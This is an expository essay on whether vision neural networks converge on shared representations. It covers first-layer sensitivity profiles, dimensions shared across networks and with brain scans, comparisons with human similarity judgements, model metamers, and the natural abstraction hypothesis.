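Gabor-like filters appear in the first layer of so many networks that researchers have long treated them as the best case for universality. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured this agreement without matching any filters. They found the main patterns of variation in small patches of the training images, which run from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. They then calculated how strongly a layer's *K* filters respond on average to each pattern *uᵢ*:

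eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

The values of *eᵢ* together make up the layer's sensitivity profile. Trained networks were most sensitive to patterns of intermediate fineness. Profiles from VGG networks with different random starts correlated at 0.97 or higher, and those from a VGG and a ResNet correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. The correlation with untrained filters was close to zero.

Two experiments count against the idea that intermediate patterns are the best ones for recognising objects. In the first, deep VGG networks learned CIFAR-10 about as well with a first layer frozen at random weights as with a trained one. Yosinski and colleagues' network became less accurate with random early layers, however, so the loss of accuracy evidently depends on how well later layers can compensate. In the second, networks trained on random labels developed nearly the same profile as those trained on real labels,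 with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, even though random labels contain no information about categories.

Chowers and Weiss explain the profile with a simplified network that has no rectification. If λᵢ is the strength of pattern *i* in the training patches, η is the step size and *t* is the number of training steps, then

eᵢ ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

For three patterns with strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, from coarse to fine, and η = 0.1, the sensitivities after 1,000 steps are in the ratio 1 to 6.3 to 1. Dividing by λ lowers the sensitivity to the coarse pattern because that pattern is so strong, and the network has barely begun to learn the fine one. The network is therefore most sensitive to the middle pattern, and the labels play no part in this. The formula also fits the profiles of real VGG and ResNet networks very well.

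Something similar seems to happen beyond the first layer. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) compared the weights of VGG networks trained on different sets of photographs. The spatial patterns in the filters were much the same across datasets and layers, and training on random labels produced slightly distorted versions of the same patterns. The weights that combine neurons were also similar across datasets, though less so. This second finding is more relevant to categories, because networks detect parts such as ears by combining neurons that detect simpler features such as edges.

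### Dimensions that many networks share

The evidence for universality in late layers comes mostly from predicting one network's activations from another's. *Same data, same features* (McNeely-White, 2020) compared ten well-known convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Weighted sums of any one network's features, plus a constant, approximated the features of any other network well.

Some of this agreement is unavoidable in the last hidden layer. The class scores are weighted sums of its activations, so two networks that give similar scores must have similar values for those sums. If the layer has 1,024 neurons and there are 1,000 class scores, the activations can't differ in many other ways.

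Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, varied the training task as well as the architecture. One set of networks had 19 architectures trained on ImageNet labels. Another contained nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles or detecting how far someone had rotated a picture. The researchers divided each layer's activations into principal components, which are independent directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. For each direction *d*, they measured

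universality = average of r(d, m) over the other networks m

where r(d, m) is how accurately a linear regression on network *m*'s activations predicts *d* for new images. They measured brain similarity in the same way, using scans of eight people who had looked at 872 of the same photographs.

Most of the more than 200,000 directions were specific to one network and were poorly predicted by the brain scans. A small number were both shared across networks and well predicted by the scans. These appeared at every depth, and in the late layers they grouped pictures into kinds such as animals, food and sports. Untrained networks also shared some directions, but these had much lower brain similarity. Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared directions with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

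This last result is easy to misread because a score based on whole similarity matrices depends mainly on the directions with the most variation. Ten dimensions can preserve the score while losing most of the detail, just as CKA hardly registered the faint outdoor neuron. The brain seems to use many more dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that information about natural scenes extends across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people share them. Comparisons weighted by variance therefore capture only part of what the brain represents, as Han (2025) also notes.

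A larger survey, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), analysed 162 networks. Dimensions that recurred in many networks were easier for people to interpret than those found in only one, and more closely tied to differences between categories. They also better predicted people's similarity judgements and activity in a late visual area of macaque brains. The dimensions specific to one network mostly reflected simpler visual properties, but they contributed just as much to the distances between images within that network.

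### Predicting which images people find similar

A comparison with people can also use their judgements, which is more direct evidence about categories than a brain scan. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected 120 photographs in each of six groups. For every pair within a group, ten online workers rated the similarity from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the average ratings with the similarity of the images' last-hidden-layer activations:

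sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here fᵢₖ is the activation of neuron *k* for image *i*. Setting every weight *wₖ* to 1 gives the network's own similarities. The researchers then fitted the weights to people's ratings, so that some neurons counted for more than others. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that the best network, a VGG, explained:

| | Original activations | Reweighted | Reweighted, tested on new images | Reliability of the ratings |
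|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| Automobiles | 51% | 79% | 58% | 83% |
| Mixed | 37% | 72% | 54% | 70% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% | 62% |
| Fruits | 27% | 53% | 36% | 57% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% | 65% |

The original activations match people's ratings fairly well for animals but poorly for furniture. People's ratings form clear clusters and a sensible hierarchy, and the original activations lack some of that structure. Most of it appears after the activations are reweighted.

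The second column overstates the improvement, though, because the images in each test pair had already appeared in other pairs during fitting. With new images, the improvement for automobiles falls from 28 percentage points to 7. The weights also transfer poorly from one group to another. Weights fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variation for animals, compared with 58% for the original activations. Weights fitted to five groups together did better, explaining between 53% and 63% of the variation in the sixth, but the figure for animals was 53%, still below the 58% for the original activations.

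Reweighting shows that the layer contains much of the information people use, in a form that is easy to extract. But the weights come from people's ratings, so the reweighted score measures the network plus a correction. Nearest neighbours depend on the network's own distances, so the first column is the relevant one for them.

A more flexible correction can improve the match further. *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (Attarian, Roads and Mozer, 2020) used judgements about birds, in which people chose which of two pictures was more like a third. VGG-16's original activations predicted 67.8% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Peterson and colleagues' method of reweighting neurons raised this to 78.0%, and a general linear transformation raised it to 90.3%, with somewhat lower accuracy on new images.

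The best transformation allowed the similarity between two birds to depend on which one was the reference. People are known to judge similarity this way. For example, someone might find North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Distance is the same in both directions, so no measure of distance between activations could fully reproduce such judgements.

A single score also does not show which properties people and networks use. Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people and a VGG-16 on a task of choosing the odd one out of three objects, and found a small set of dimensions that could account for the choices of each. People relied mostly on dimensions of meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food. The network's dimensions included some of these but were mainly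 visual. People and the network can therefore choose the same odd one out for different reasons, for instance when the objects are two brown animals and a white cup.

Training can remove at least part of this difference. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained one model to reproduce people's similarity judgements, then used it to adjust other vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements more closely on both fine distinctions and broad ones, such as living versus non-living. They also generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of images. This suggests that human-like similarity is useful for recognition, but the need for the adjustment is evidence that ordinary training doesn't fully produce it.

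### Images that match only for the network

All these judgements concern photographs of recognisable things. Model metamers are used to test the reverse question, whether images that produce the same activations in a network also look the same to people. The term comes from colour science, where metamers are different mixtures of light that people see as the same colour.

Any two patches that differ only in the middle column are metamers for the 3 × 3 vertical-edge filter. To make metamers for a whole layer, researchers start from noise and adjust the pixels until the layer's activations match those for a chosen photograph. If the match is close enough, all later layers receive the same input, and the network gives both images the same label.

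Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made such images for many networks and asked people to name what they showed. People could usually recognise images matched at early layers, but those matched at late layers were often unrecognisable, even when the network had been trained without labels.

The picture changes beyond recognition while the network's activations stay the same, so the late layers must be insensitive to differences that matter a great deal to people. A high score on similarity judgements can't rule this out, because those tests use photographs and never include such images. These images differ from adversarial examples, in which a change that people can't see alters the network's label.

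Other networks often failed to recognise the images too, and the images that people found hardest were generally hard for those networks. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that its task didn't require it to. Changes to training, including adversarial training, made the images more recognisable but didn't remove the gap.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which treats convergence as evidence about the world. An abstraction is a summary that discards most of the detail about something but keeps what is useful for predicting other things. To predict where a thrown ball will land, for example, you need its position and velocity but not the arrangement of its molecules. According to the hypothesis, the world is structured so that a wide range of learners will find and use some of the same abstractions.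 "Dog" might be one, since knowing that an animal is a dog tells you a lot about its diet, teeth and sounds.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that models approach a shared structure as their size and data coverage increase. This hypothesis predicts trends in models, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis also includes a proposed reason for them.

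Supporters can point to networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles, which share dimensions with networks trained on labels, and to DINOv2, which groups photographs by category without having seen any labels. Larger and better-performing networks are also more similar to each other, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). If the features were arbitrary, we would expect better networks to find more varied solutions. The comparison with brains is perhaps the most persuasive evidence, because brains have a different structure and learn differently, yet the dimensions they share with networks are the ones that networks share with each other. The same paper acknowledges that the extent of the match with brains is still controversial.

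The main objection is that these networks already have too much in common. Nearly all of them learned from photographs that people took, usually with an object in the middle of the frame, and many learned from the same 1,000 classes. They are also trained by gradient descent and often use convolution. Twenty networks trained on ImageNet therefore don't provide twenty independent pieces of evidence.

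The first layer shows how this can happen. Its sensitivity profile is among the most consistent results in the field, and the statistics of image patches and the number of training steps largely account for it. Those statistics are part of the world, so it seems reasonable to expect any learner that sees enough of the world to find edges. It doesn't follow that every learner will find dogs, because networks trained on random labels also developed the first-layer profile, and random labels can't teach a network which animals are dogs.

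If shared training explains the convergence, changing the training should reduce it, and sometimes it does. Mahaut and Baroni found that iGPT's last layers don't group images by category. In the survey of 162 networks, a family of models each trained on a single visual task had little in common with the rest, especially when the task concerned geometry rather than meaning. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions universality in brains as well as networks. "Umwelt" is the biological term for the world as a particular animal experiences it. The paper cites studies of how learning to read and childhood experience with Pokémon affect the visual cortex.

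A weaker version of the hypothesis avoids much of this difficulty. Learners that face similar data and demands may converge on similar concepts, even if some other learners would not. Both versions predict agreement on ordinary photographs, so finding more of it can't show which version is right.

Metamers are more informative. If a late layer had learned the same concept of a dog that people have, an image that produces the same activations as a photo of a dog should look like a dog, and often it doesn't. But a supporter can say that ImageNet classifiers are limited and have only partly learned the concept, and that their metamers should become recognisable as networks improve. A better test would remove the shared influences one at a time. For example, researchers could train networks without labels on video that nobody framed or selected, such as footage from floor-cleaning robots, and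 check whether the late-layer dimensions that recur in today's networks still appear.
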